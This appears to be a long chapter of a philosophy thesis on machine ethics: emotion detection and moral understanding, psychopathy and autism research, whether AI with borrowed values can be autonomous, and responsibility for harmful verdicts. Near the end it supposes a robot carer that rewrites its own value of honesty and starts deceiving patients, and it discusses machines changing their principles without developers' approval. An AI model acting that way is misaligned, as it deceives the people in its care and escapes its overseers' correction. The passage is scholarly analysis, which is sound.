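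## Whether recognising emotions can give moral understanding

A judge may see that the prisoner is frightened and the victim's family is angry, and still have to work out what sentence is fair. Emotion detection could give an algorithm the same information. Whether that would bring the algorithm closer to understanding fairness depends partly on what "recognising an emotion" means, because the phrase covers several abilities that usually go together in people.

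### Labelling, predicting, sharing and being moved

Suppose a manager has to tell his colleague Ruth that she is losing her job. He could respond to her feelings in four ways:

- Labelling. He sees her face, or reads her email afterwards, and concludes that she is frightened.
- Predicting. Before he tells her, he works out that she will be frightened, because he knows she has just taken on a mortgage.
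- Sharing. Her fear makes him feel afraid too.
- Being moved. Her fear matters to him, and he does something because of it, such as asking the company to give her more notice.

Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, uses psychologists' terms for different kinds of empathy. "Cognitive empathy" is the ability to infer what someone thinks or feels. "Affective empathy" includes "emotional contagion", which is catching their emotion, and "sympathy", which is feeling concern about them. Sympathy need not match the other person's feeling. If a friend is crying over her dead dog, you may feel compassion rather than grief.

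People can have one of these abilities without the others. A con man predicts his victim's hopes well but is not moved by them. A baby may cry because another baby is crying, although it can't label anything. A paramedic can be moved by a patient's panic without sharing it, and sharing it would probably make her worse at the job.

Emotion detection only labels emotions. The Hokkaido program's web search goes a little further towards predicting them, because it estimates which emotions usually follow an act. But it would return the same list for Ruth as for a colleague who had been hoping for redundancy pay. A chatbot can take such details into account if the user mentions them. We have no good evidence that either system shares anyone's feelings. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a machine could be moved without feeling anything, but the Hokkaido program isn't moved on either view,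 since it only uses the emotions it finds to print a verdict.

Emotion labels can still be morally useful. A robot carer that can't tell when patients are frightened will probably frighten them more often. If it detects that a patient is afraid, that fact may be a reason to stop. To understand the reason, the robot would also have to grasp why the patient's fear counts against continuing, and when something else matters more.

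### Where emotion and wrongness come apart

Even a perfect emotion detector would fail to tell right acts from wrong ones in many ordinary cases, because wrong acts don't always cause anger or sadness and right acts don't always cause joy.

Detecting a person's emotions is not enough to tell whether they acted rightly. Suppose a woman reports her brother to the police for beating his son, and a man leaves his sick wife because he is bored with looking after her. Both cry, and both feel relieved. A detector that read their diaries would find the same two emotions in each, although only the woman did the right thing.

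People can also enjoy cruelty. Some pupils might humiliate a classmate and post a video of it. If two hundred others reply with jokes and one girl writes that it made her feel sick, counting the emotions in the replies would produce a very favourable verdict, although only the girl responded well.

A fair penalty can upset everyone who knows it affects them. When a drunk driver loses his licence, he is miserable and his wife is angry that she now has to drive him to work. The people he might have run over feel nothing about it, because they will never know that it protected them.

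Some victims say nothing. A care worker who steals small sums from residents with dementia may leave no trace of anger or sadness. Babies and animals don't write either. The Hokkaido program identified joy as the most common emotion for eating beef, but the text it used was presumably written only by people who eat it.

Counting only the victims' emotions would help with the video, but the program would first have to identify the victim. It can't pick whoever suffers most, because the drunk driver is the one who suffers most when he loses his licence, and nobody has wronged him. To recognise that, the program would need to determine what he was entitled to, which requires part of the moral understanding that the emotions were supposed to provide. The residents in the care home would still have no emotions to count.

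Emotions are still often good evidence. If a normally calm colleague is furious about a decision, it is worth asking why and considering whether she is right, but her answer matters more than the label "furious".

### Recognising feelings without having them

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built GenEth, think an ethical machine must recognise people's feelings but should not have feelings of its own. It can't weigh harm to a patient without knowing what distresses that patient. Feelings of its own could stop it from doing the right thing, since anger or jealousy often leads people to do what they know is wrong.

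The Andersons accept that their machines would not be full ethical agents. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they say that ethical machines lack the qualities that allow us to hold people morally responsible. They consider this an advantage, because they don't want machines to be able to act unethically and they want any blame to fall on the designers and builders.

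Their worry about being carried away is a good reason to keep jealousy out of a machine, but a weaker reason to keep out every feeling, because guilt and tenderness sometimes correct our mistakes. A doctor who has convinced himself that a painful test is necessary may think again when he finds he can't look at the patient.

The opposing view is that a moral judge needs sympathy, which involves feeling. The eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith thought we should judge our conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would feel about it. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, asks whether a machine could be this spectator. It might know about far more kinds of life than any one person. But he thinks a spectator must understand emotions as well as follow moral rules, because "there cannot be true sympathy" without that understanding.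 A spectator that learned its sentiments from one society would also learn that society's prejudices, and its advice might strengthen them. Tomczak therefore suggests using such a machine for an extra, dispassionate opinion and leaving the responsibility with the user.

Understanding an emotion might mean knowing what causes it and what it leads people to do, or it might mean knowing how it feels. The Andersons' machine could have the first kind of understanding. If sympathy requires the second kind, the machine can't sympathise with anyone. The Andersons could reply that a patient needs the right dose more than she needs sympathy. That reply is convincing when the machine's task is to give medication, but less convincing when the patient has just learned that she is dying.

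Feeling might also help us to notice what matters. According to Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*, Aristotle held that acting well requires perceiving the situation correctly, which takes emotional as well as rational capacities. For example, a host who is fond of a shy guest may see at once that a joke has hurt him, while the other guests notice only that he has gone quiet. If Aristotle is right, people whose emotions are impaired should miss things that others see, and psychologists can test whether they do.

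### What sentimentalists and rationalists expect

Sentimentalists, most famously Hume, think that moral judgement depends on feeling, while rationalists, most famously Kant, think it depends on reason. Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could want everyone to follow. *Compassionate and cognitively diverse* describes his example of a man who is committed to other people's good and helps them regardless of his own feelings. Kant thought that helping in this way shows the moral worth of the man's character.

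If sentimentalists are right, people with blunted emotions should make worse moral judgements, and changing someone's emotions should change their verdicts. If rationalists are right, people who lose feeling should still be able to make moral judgements as long as they can reason, so rationalists have more cause to be optimistic about a machine that reasons well and feels nothing.

Much of the evidence comes from a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised in the 1970s. He described a child who broke a rule, such as by hitting someone or wearing pyjamas to school, and asked whether the act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it or the teacher allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that by their fourth birthday, most children think hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine. Turiel called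 rules like the one against hitting moral and rules like the one about pyjamas conventional.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed a sentimentalist explanation, that we treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it arouses strong feelings. To test this, he described a disgusting act that he thought was harmless, in which a dinner guest spits in his own glass of water before drinking it. People tended to say that this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, and those who were easily disgusted were more likely to say so.

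Edward Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment and asked participants whether Bill's behaviour had affected anyone badly. 71% thought it had affected the other guests. They also measured participants' sensitivity to disgust two weeks before telling them about Bill, instead of straight afterwards, and found that it no longer predicted whether they would condemn him regardless of the local rules. So the participants were probably responding to the harm they thought Bill had done to the other guests.

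Other researchers have tried to change people's moral judgements by disgusting them with something irrelevant, such as a bad smell or taste. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* combines 50 such studies. On average, disgust made moral judgements harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the effect to −0.01, which is effectively zero. These results count against the view that passing emotions control our moral judgements, but they don't show whether we could have acquired moral concepts without ever having had feelings about other people.

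### The evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. It seems a natural test case for sentimentalism, since psychopathic people often reason well but care little about the people they hurt.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's test to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopathic offenders distinguished moral from conventional rules as most adults do, but the psychopathic ones did not. Blair argued that people without empathy don't see another person's suffering as a special reason against an act, so they treat hurting someone like breaking any other rule. Several philosophers concluded that psychopathic people don't really make moral judgements.

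Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the offenders' mistakes didn't quite fit that explanation. If they had thought all rules were mere conventions, they should have said that hitting was acceptable when the teacher allowed it. Instead, they tended to say that breaking any rule, even a trivial one, was wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair suspected that they were trying to appear reformed. If he was right, the test was partly measuring how prisoners wanted to be seen. The sample was also very small, with ten people in each group.

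Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, repeated the test with 109 offenders. So that nobody could look good by condemning everything, they told the offenders that exactly half of the acts were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked which ones. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, whereas intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance. Offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy scale did do worse, which gives sentimentalists some support, but Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

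Levy objects that Blair had asked offenders what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas the retest in effect asked them to predict what most people would think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without condemning them herself. An intelligent offender may similarly have learned how other people use the word "wrong", and being told that half the acts belonged in each group would have made his task easier.

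Whatever the offenders believed, Levy's anthropologist describes the Hokkaido program at its best well. The program would identify which acts Japanese bloggers condemn without condemning any of them itself.

Later reviews suggest that psychopathy has only a small effect on moral judgement. In 2013, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the retest, and Jana Schaich Borg reviewed studies that used Turiel's test and five other methods. They concluded that any deficits "seem subtle". *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual moral decisions and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in decisions and about 1% in reasoning.

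Even the larger figure may not measure a defect. Participants faced dilemmas such as whether to push one man off a bridge to stop a train that would kill five people. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice the one as the psychopathic response, but many utilitarian philosophers would give the same answer for reasons they could defend.

A small average effect can also hide larger ones. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy were linked to opposite moral decisions among offenders, which could help explain why studies that use only a total score disagree. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* describes three studies in which psychopathic traits made little difference to judgements about hurting people physically but a clear difference to judgements about frightening them. This fits sentimentalism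 better than the averages do. Anyone can learn a rule against breaking people's arms, but someone who is unmoved by other people's fear may find it harder to see why frightening them is wrong.

Knowing what is wrong is also different from avoiding it. In a study of 102 students, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, those with strong psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they considered acceptable. The common summary that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care may still be too simple. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses an online study that asked some participants for their own verdicts and others for society's. The results suggest that psychopathy is related both to people's personal standards and to their understanding of what society accepts.

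### Kennett's argument from autism

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argues that a lack of empathy doesn't explain why psychopathic people behave badly. Researchers have often described autism as involving a lack of empathy, yet many autistic people are conscientious and care deeply about doing the right thing. Kennett thinks the difference is "reverence for reason", a concern to act on reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position, which autistic people can have and psychopathic people lack. She thinks this supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's. Her argument is about autistic people whom the literature calls "high-functioning".

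Bollard replies that the two groups lack different things. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what someone else is feeling, but once they know, they tend to respond much as others do. In one experiment, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough to notice, they reacted and offered comfort as often as the other children. In another, autistic participants were worse than a control group at inferring people's feelings from photographs, but when the researchers told them the right answers, their emotional reactions were about as strong as the control group's.

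One of Bollard's examples is Jerry, a fourteen-year-old autistic boy who left his family during a day trip and walked ten miles back to their hotel. He told nobody because it didn't occur to him that they would worry. He failed to predict their feelings, which doesn't show that he was indifferent to them. Psychopathic people seem to have the opposite difficulty, since they are usually good at working out what others think and feel.

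Bollard's reply weakens Kennett's conclusion considerably. If autistic people can be moved by others' distress, their moral agency doesn't show that concern for reasons is enough on its own. Bollard thinks their affective empathy plays an important part in allowing them to act out of reverence for reason. But Kennett's examples may still support a more modest claim, that a good moral agent can work out by explicit reasoning what other people see at a glance. That would matter for machines, which might have to do the same.

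The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Autism and Sociopathy* set out two ways to interpret the comparison. One is that both groups understand morality equally well and differ only in motivation. The other is that they have similar empathy, but only autistic people understand the difference between moral and conventional rules. The second interpretation now looks doubtful, because Bollard's evidence suggests that their empathy differs and the 2012 retest casts doubt on the supposed difference in understanding.

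### Why neither group is a good model of a machine

In one respect, a machine that detects emotions well resembles a psychopathic person more than an autistic one. It can label and perhaps predict people's feelings, which psychopathic people usually do well and autistic people often find difficult, but it does not obviously share those feelings or care about them. So emotion detection would give the machine an ability that has not made psychopathic people behave well.

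The resemblance is limited, though, because psychopathic people have feelings of their own. They enjoy things, get bored and lose their temper, and many of their crimes serve their own desires. A machine that felt nothing wouldn't hurt someone out of boredom, but it might still do a great deal of harm for other reasons, such as a badly chosen goal. Psychopathy also involves impulsiveness and poor planning, so we can't attribute all of psychopathic people's wrongdoing to their lack of empathy.

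Autistic people are an even worse model of an unfeeling machine, because they can be frightened, hurt, fond of people and upset by injustice. An autistic woman may have to work out that her friend is offended before she concludes that she should apologise, but she knows what it is like to be offended.

Both groups also grew up among people who comforted them, scolded them and explained things to them. Even someone with very little empathy has felt pain and wanted it to stop. The human evidence can show what happens when some emotional abilities are weak, but Véliz's requirement concerns a being that has never felt anything, and no psychologist has been able to test one. So her disagreement with Semler about whether such a being could understand harm remains unresolved.

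### What errors do to the verdict

In practice, many of the labels are wrong, although the argument so far has mostly assumed they are correct. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and concluded that a face is an unreliable guide to a person's emotion. People often don't scowl when they are angry, and they sometimes scowl when they are only concentrating. Tomczak notes that emotion detection is still contested and that researchers don't agree on how many emotions people can express without words. Written language can also mislead, because people use cheerful words sarcastically, as in "Great, someone's stolen my bike."

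Some simple arithmetic shows how such errors affect a moral verdict. Suppose a program calls an act bad if at least two-thirds of the sentences about it express negative emotions, which is close to the Hokkaido rule. Let *p* be the true share of negative sentences and *a* the detector's accuracy, and assume that it is equally accurate for negative and positive sentences. The share it reports as negative will be, on average:

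*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

If 70% of the sentences are negative and the detector is right 80% of the time, it will classify 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, as negative. The program will then label the act "ambiguous" when it should have labelled it "bad". The true share of negative sentences would have to reach about 78% for the program to label the act "bad". Collecting more sentences won't solve this, because the errors will still pull the result towards an even split.

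Errors that go mostly in one direction can be worse. A detector might classify every happy sentence correctly but mistake 40% of the complaints for joy because they are sarcastic. If 90% of the sentences about an act were complaints, the detector would label only 54% of all the sentences as negative. People who complain sarcastically would have less influence on the verdict than people who complain plainly, although their complaints might be just as good.

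A robot that reads one person's face can't rely on being right on average. If it mistakes a patient's fear for anger, it may call a security guard when it should have stepped back, and its accuracy with most other people won't help that patient.

Better detectors would reduce these errors but would not always improve the moral verdict. If the pupils who watched their classmate's humiliation had written sarcastic jokes that an older program couldn't interpret, a better one would detect their amusement and count even more joy in favour of the humiliation.

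## Whether a system that takes its values from others can be autonomous

Even if the Hokkaido program labelled every emotion correctly, its verdicts would still depend on who had written about an act and how they felt. If most of those writers are wrong, the program will be wrong too. Yet most of us also got our first values from other people, and we don't usually think this stops us from governing ourselves. So if borrowed values prevent a machine from being autonomous, the fact that they came from others can't be the only reason.

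### When the verdict changes but the act does not

Suppose someone asks the program about "hiring a former prisoner", and it finds 100 emotion words: 60 for joy, 20 for fear and 20 for dislike. Joy has more than half of the matches, so under the 2013 rule no other category counts and the verdict is "good". The next month a former prisoner robs his employer. Every news site reports the story, bloggers write about it, and the program finds another 80 words for fear. Fear now has 100 of 180 matches, or 56%, so the verdict changes to "bad".

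One robbery is almost no evidence about former prisoners in general, so hiring a former prisoner is as right or wrong as it was a month earlier. None of the original writers has changed their mind either. The verdict would have changed in the same way if a single campaigner had written all the new posts under different names.

A change in what people write is sometimes a good reason to change a verdict. If bloggers come to fear lining houses with asbestos because doctors have linked it to cancer, the verdict on using it should change too. But the program would respond in the same way to a change that had no good reason behind it. The check against reliable sources that Rzepka and Araki planned might distinguish the two, but it would not help if bloggers simply came to despise former prisoners.

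A relativist might say that hiring former prisoners really has become wrong, because an act is wrong if society disapproves of it. But then any reformer would be mistaken until she won over the majority, and right from then on.

The news can sway people's judgement too. An employer might turn down an applicant in the week of the robbery and realise a month later that the headlines had frightened him. The program would return to its earlier verdict only if the bloggers' mood improved.

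### Hills on moral deference

Moral deference means adopting a moral verdict because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, discusses an example by the philosopher Alison Hills, whose account of moral understanding Semler also uses. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend who is usually reliable. When the friend says that eating meat is wrong, Eleanor believes it.

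Many people find this unsatisfactory even if the friend is right, although they would see nothing odd in taking the friend's word for the time of a train. Hills calls them "pessimists" about moral testimony. They object to treating someone else's word as enough, but usually not to children learning morality in this way, or to adults taking advice and then thinking about it for themselves.

Hills thinks the problem is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, because she has a conclusion without the reasons for it. Gudmunsen points out that she might not even realise that it is also wrong to eat chicken. Her friend, who presumably has reasons, could work out what they imply about eggs or leather.

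Others explain the problem differently. Robert Howell thinks a belief Eleanor takes from her friend may not fit the rest of her character. Andreas Mogensen thinks the beliefs that guide our lives ought to express who we are, and Eleanor's new belief expresses who her friend is. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa raise the more practical difficulty that we can't easily tell who is good at moral judgement. You can test a mechanic's repair by trying to start the car, but Eleanor has no similar way to check her friend's answer.

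Moral deference can still be sensible. A manager who knows he tends to favour men might reasonably accept a colleague's view that he has treated a woman unfairly, even if he can't yet see it himself. He has a reason to trust her, and he could stop if her judgement turned out to be poor. The Hokkaido program, by contrast, relies on bloggers for every verdict, and it was the researchers who decided that the bloggers deserved this trust.

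The bloggers haven't given the program moral testimony. Someone who writes that he was furious about a colleague's promotion may know that she deserved it. Gudmunsen argues that one can defer to people who don't intend to testify, for example by copying what they do, so the program may still count as deferring, though often to people who weren't making a moral judgement.

### Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine

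In his University of Leeds thesis, Seyed Zacharus Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that artificial agents normally can't meet both conditions. They can respond to moral reasons by relying on human judgement, but then they are no longer autonomous.

His main example is an imaginary "Moral Decision Machine". Its designers collect a vast database of moral decisions from hundreds of years of human history, together with the facts of each situation. In a new situation, the machine finds a past one that matches in every relevant respect and does what the person did then. At a siege, for example, it might find an earlier siege with a similar building and hostage-taker, and repeat what the negotiator did then, including how she explained her plan to her colleagues. If the situation changes, it searches again.

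Gudmunsen thinks this machine would respond to moral reasons about as well as people do, without needing emotions, consciousness or a set of moral rules. He admits it might be erratic. It could begin by copying a patient negotiator and then, when the hostage-taker refused to surrender, copy an aggressive one who stormed the building. He doesn't think this would make it incompetent, since most negotiators respond to roughly the same reasons. That seems too generous, because even if patience and force might each be a reasonable plan, suddenly switching between them could get the hostages killed.

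It is also doubtful that the machine understands anything. Gudmunsen says that it might be unable to identify or understand the reasons it responds to, but later says that it has moral understanding *because* it responds to them adequately. On Hills's account, copying the right action, or the speech that went with it, is not enough for understanding. The designers would also have to decide which similarities between two sieges are relevant before the machine could search for a match. That is partly a moral question, for example when they decide whether it matters that the hostage-taker is mentally ill.

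These objections don't threaten Gudmunsen's main conclusion, because he doesn't consider the machine a moral agent either. It always defers to somebody in its database and has no other way to respond to moral reasons. If moral deference undermines autonomy, the machine is not autonomous and can't be responsible for what it does.

He thinks the same argument applies to many real systems, including those that people control directly and those that learn from human feedback. He treats systems that work from human writing, such as language models, as a possible borderline case. The text they learn from contains both sides of almost every moral dispute, so a language model can't just adopt "what people think" and has to favour some views over others. But the feedback and written principles that push it towards those views also come from people.

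### Do people borrow their values too?

The usual reply is that people also take their values from others. We learn from our parents that lying is wrong long before we can judge whether they are right, so if learning values from others ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, tell a story that seems to support this reply. A boy adopts the values of his father, a tyrannical soldier, and grows up to be a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing for money, he begins to feel uncomfortable and question his aims. He goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä wonder whether we could even imagine such a story about a robot.

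The soldier's son fits a definition of autonomy that they quote from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. Dworkin defines autonomy as the ability to reflect critically on one's preferences and desires, and either identify with them or change them. The definition doesn't specify where those desires must come from. If it is right, a machine with borrowed values could be autonomous as long as it could reflect on those values and identify with or change them, as the son did.

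Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot might not be responsible for its actions even if it had all the capacities that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values, because it also matters how it acquired those capacities. They grant the capacities for the sake of argument because they have noticed that whenever a philosopher names one that robots lack, engineers say they can build it into the next generation.

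Their argument relies on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has a fuller life outside work and works less. When the dean can't persuade Beth to change, he hires scientists to secretly give her Ann's values. Beth is surprised by how much she now wants to work, but she wholeheartedly approves. Most people would say that Ann governs herself and Beth does not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If they are right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

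Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot's character is much like what the scientists did to Beth. But the scientists overrode values Beth already had, whereas a new robot has none to override. Mele also discusses a case closer to the robot's, in which a powerful being called Diana creates an embryo, knowing that it will grow into a man who does a particular thing thirty years later. He suggests that anyone who thinks people can be responsible in a world where earlier causes determine everything should consider this man responsible too. So Hakli and Mäkelä can't draw their conclusion about robots from Beth's case alone.

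Gudmunsen also thinks that their reply doesn't address the point about human upbringing, and he tries to give a better one. On his view, you are not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the "causal source" of it, roughly the cause that most reliably explains it. When you go home from work, the causal source is normally your own decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. The causal source of a robot's behaviour is usually its designers' choices. Parents influence their children, but unless they indoctrinate them, they aren't the causal source of most of what their children do.

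This test has some odd results. It counts a fox as autonomous, even though a fox can't examine any of its values, because evolution explains most of what a fox does and evolution is not an agent. It also implies that Beth would still be autonomous if a freak electrical field had changed her mind exactly as the scientists did, unless somebody had arranged the accident. Gudmunsen accepts this. But Beth couldn't tell the two histories apart, and she had no chance to consider the change beforehand in either. The lack of that chance seems to explain what went wrong better than the involvement of another agent does.

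It may therefore matter less where values came from than whether their owner can really examine and revise them. Gudmunsen discusses Bartek Chomanski's example of artificial servants designed to find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. The designers might also let the servants reflect on this desire, but it would be so strong that they would almost certainly approve of it. Some sects similarly encourage children to ask questions but teach them that doubting the leader is a sickness. We have good reason to ask where such values came from, because the answer may show that reflection could never have led their owner to reject them.

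A person can also really examine a value by using other values that came from someone else. The soldier's son may have judged his killing by another value he had learned as a child, such as that it is wrong to hurt people who have done you no harm. He only had to notice that two of his values conflicted and be able to give one of them up. The Hokkaido program never compares its verdicts, so it would not detect a conflict if it called hiring a former prisoner "bad" and giving people a second chance "good".

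### Robots that grow up among people

Some researchers hope to give machines more independent values by letting the machines develop them. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, object to rules that designers impose, such as Asimov's laws. They want a robot's values to start from its own body. The robot would have a simulated physiology, with artificial hormones and internal variables that it must keep within safe limits. It would learn about right and wrong by interacting with people, as children do, though more quickly.

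Their model begins with four emotional states. A robot is in a state of hope when it expects something good and of fear when it expects something bad. If the good thing doesn't happen, the result is frustration, and if the bad thing doesn't happen, it is relief. Balkenius and colleagues combine these into a single value:

Value = hope + relief − fear − frustration

Shame is fear of social punishment, such as contempt, and pride is hope of praise. Suppose a robot is about to take a toy from a child. If its hope of enjoying the toy is 0.2 and its fear of a scolding is 0.7, the value of taking the toy is −0.5, which counts against doing so.

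A robot of this kind could also learn by watching. In the researchers' basic scenario, the robot sees one person hit another, who then cries out in pain. It should work out who caused the harm, respond with something like anger or compassion, and perhaps step in.

The robot has an advantage over the Hokkaido program because it has evidence about the victim as well as about public opinion. If a crowd laughs while a boy is being hit, the robot can still detect that he is in pain. If it gave his pain enough weight, it might side with him against the crowd.

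Balkenius and colleagues want robots to take on the moral values of the people around them, and they expect robots with different upbringings to end up with different values. A robot raised this way might learn to side with the crowd. If its family praised it for frightening the neighbours, it would learn to be proud of doing so. If its shame were only the expectation of punishment, it would also have no reason to feel ashamed of something that nobody would ever discover. To criticise its family, the robot would need to be able to question whether their praise was deserved, and growing up among them would not guarantee that ability.

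### Values that evolve

Gudmunsen wants to remove human influence almost completely. He proposes evolving moral agents from simple digital organisms that copy themselves with small random changes and compete to survive. He argues that if nobody chose the agents' values, no one else would be the causal source of what they did.

Researchers have already done something like this on a small scale. In a system called Avida, a team led by Jeff Clune let digital organisms acquire, through mutation, a tendency to help others with similar genes to their own disadvantage. These organisms did better than those that helped nobody and those that helped everyone. But the researchers had designed the environment to test that idea and included this kind of help among the possible mutations. Gudmunsen thinks this is too much interference for the organisms to count as autonomous.

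He would prefer a simulated world with changing climates, many ways to survive and its own simple physics, so that organisms could evolve abilities that no programmer had thought of. If the designers generated 10,000 such worlds, they should pick one at random, because choosing the most promising would make them partly responsible for what evolved there. He expects cooperation to evolve, because it is useful in so many environments, and perhaps eventually the social abilities of a chimpanzee.

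Moral concepts would be much harder to get, because on Earth they have evolved only once. One of Gudmunsen's suggestions is to connect an evolved organism to a language model, which would put the organism's reasoning into words and draw out general principles. He recognises that this might threaten the organism's autonomy, but replies that people don't invent their own language either. The reply is partly right, but a language model has learned moral opinions along with the vocabulary, so connecting one would bring back some of the borrowing of values that evolution was supposed to avoid.

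Evolved values might not be good ones either. Evolution favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, and Gudmunsen accepts that this doesn't make it right. He notes that a tendency to abandon one's children in desperate circumstances might evolve. The organisms in Avida did well by favouring their relatives, which would be nepotism in a public official. A value also doesn't become more one's own just because it came from natural selection instead of from one's mother, since the organism would still have to be able to question it.

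### Systems that criticise their own verdicts

The "constitutional" training described earlier has a language model revise its answers to fit written principles, so it cannot correct a bad principle. If the principles said that employers should never hire former prisoners, the model would become better at applying that rule. The training is therefore less like what the soldier's son did than it sounds, though it sounds much closer than evolution does.

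A model can find fault with a principle if someone asks it to. It might point out that a ban on hiring former prisoners conflicts with another principle on its list, such as giving people a fair chance, and suggest dropping the ban. This is an advance on the Hokkaido program, and it requires only borrowed values, since each principle can be checked against the others. But the developers still decide whether to retrain the model, so the ban stays if they prefer it. The son, by contrast, acted on his doubts and quit being a mercenary without his father's permission.

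Engineers could remove this restriction by letting a model change its own principles permanently. Whether they should is a different question.

### The freedom to reject good values

A system that is free to reject bad values can also reject good ones. If a soldier's son can become a peace activist through reflection, a peace activist's son can reflect just as much and become a mercenary.

A robot carer whose designers taught it never to deceive patients might notice that patients are often calmer when their relatives lie to them, and conclude that calm matters more than honesty. It would have examined one of its values and changed it for a reason, but most of us would think the change was for the worse. Human carers sometimes reach the same conclusion, but their colleagues can argue with them, and one nurse's change of mind affects only her own patients. If robots of the same model share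 software, they might all start lying to patients on the same day.

If the designers allowed only changes that improved the robot's values, they would have to decide what counted as an improvement, and the robot would be free only to agree with them. The Andersons avoid this problem because they do not want machines that could act unethically.

A compromise would be to let a machine argue for changing its values but leave the decision to people. We treat junior doctors somewhat like this. A doctor who thinks a hospital's visiting rules are cruel can say so at a meeting, but she shouldn't simply ignore them on the night shift. Gudmunsen hopes artificial moral agents will offer a non-human point of view that might expose prejudices all humans share. This arrangement would provide much of that benefit, since we could still learn from the machine's objections.

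The machine would still have less moral autonomy than the doctor. If the hospital told her to do something monstrous, she could refuse or resign, whereas a machine that could only make suggestions would have to carry on.

### Who answers for a harmful verdict

If a system can't be responsible for its verdicts, people have to answer for the harm those verdicts cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional accounts of responsibility describe people whose actions have clear and direct consequences, and that technology complicates this by affecting what we decide and how.

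Suppose a company builds the Hokkaido method into an advice app, and a school gives the app to its pupils. A twelve-year-old girl asks whether it is wrong to tell a teacher about a friend whose father hits him. Bloggers often write angrily about people who tell tales, so the app answers "bad". She keeps quiet, and a week later her friend is in hospital.

Philosophers usually say that someone is responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have known what might happen. In this case, those conditions lead to different conclusions about the developer, the school and the girl.

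The developer had the most control and knowledge. It knew that the app counts emotional words without checking what people are angry about, so it should have expected bad answers to some serious questions. It could have blocked questions about violence at home and told children where to get help. The developer can't blame the bloggers for the verdict, just as a newspaper that prints readers' home remedies without checking them can't blame the readers when someone is poisoned. The bloggers didn't know that anyone would use their posts as advice, whereas the developer chose to use them.

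The school is the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use. It chose to give children the app, and its staff could have found the problem by spending an afternoon asking obvious questions. If the developer had lied about its tests, the school would be less to blame, but it would still have been careless to rely on the developer's word for something so important.

The girl who used the app deserves hardly any blame, because she trusted something her school had given her. A teacher who had seen the bruises, consulted the app and done nothing would be seriously at fault, because he should have recognised its answer as absurd and it was his job to protect the boy. Relying on the app would not excuse him, just as relying on a panel of ethicists would not excuse Sparrow's Adam.

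*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats responsibility as a role that human and artificial agents can share within a system of people and technology. This works well for tasks. The school could make the app responsible for alerting a member of staff whenever a child mentions violence. If the alert failed, Floridi and Sanders could call the app accountable as the source of the harm, but a person would still have to explain to the boy's mother why nobody had tested it.

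People and machines might also be responsible together, as a group. Hakli and Mäkelä consider such "hybrid" agents in their later article, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). The school could apologise as an institution, pay compensation and change its rules, but it could do all of that just as well if we regarded the app as part of its equipment, like a faulty fire alarm.

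Sometimes a machine will do harm for which neither it nor any human being is responsible, which philosophers call a "responsibility gap". Such gaps are probably rarer than they appear, because people can often foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing the particular case. The developer could have predicted that a child would eventually ask something like the girl's question, though not that question itself. Where everyone has taken reasonable care, we can still require the company to compensate the victim and repair the system without pretending that someone behaved badly.

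The individual verdicts of more independent machines would be harder to predict, and Gudmunsen's designers would deliberately avoid controlling what their organisms came to value. But the designers would still decide whether to release such a machine. If they released it *because* its values would be its own, they could hardly excuse themselves later by saying they hadn't known what those values would be.

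## Whether behaviour can show the difference between simulation and agency

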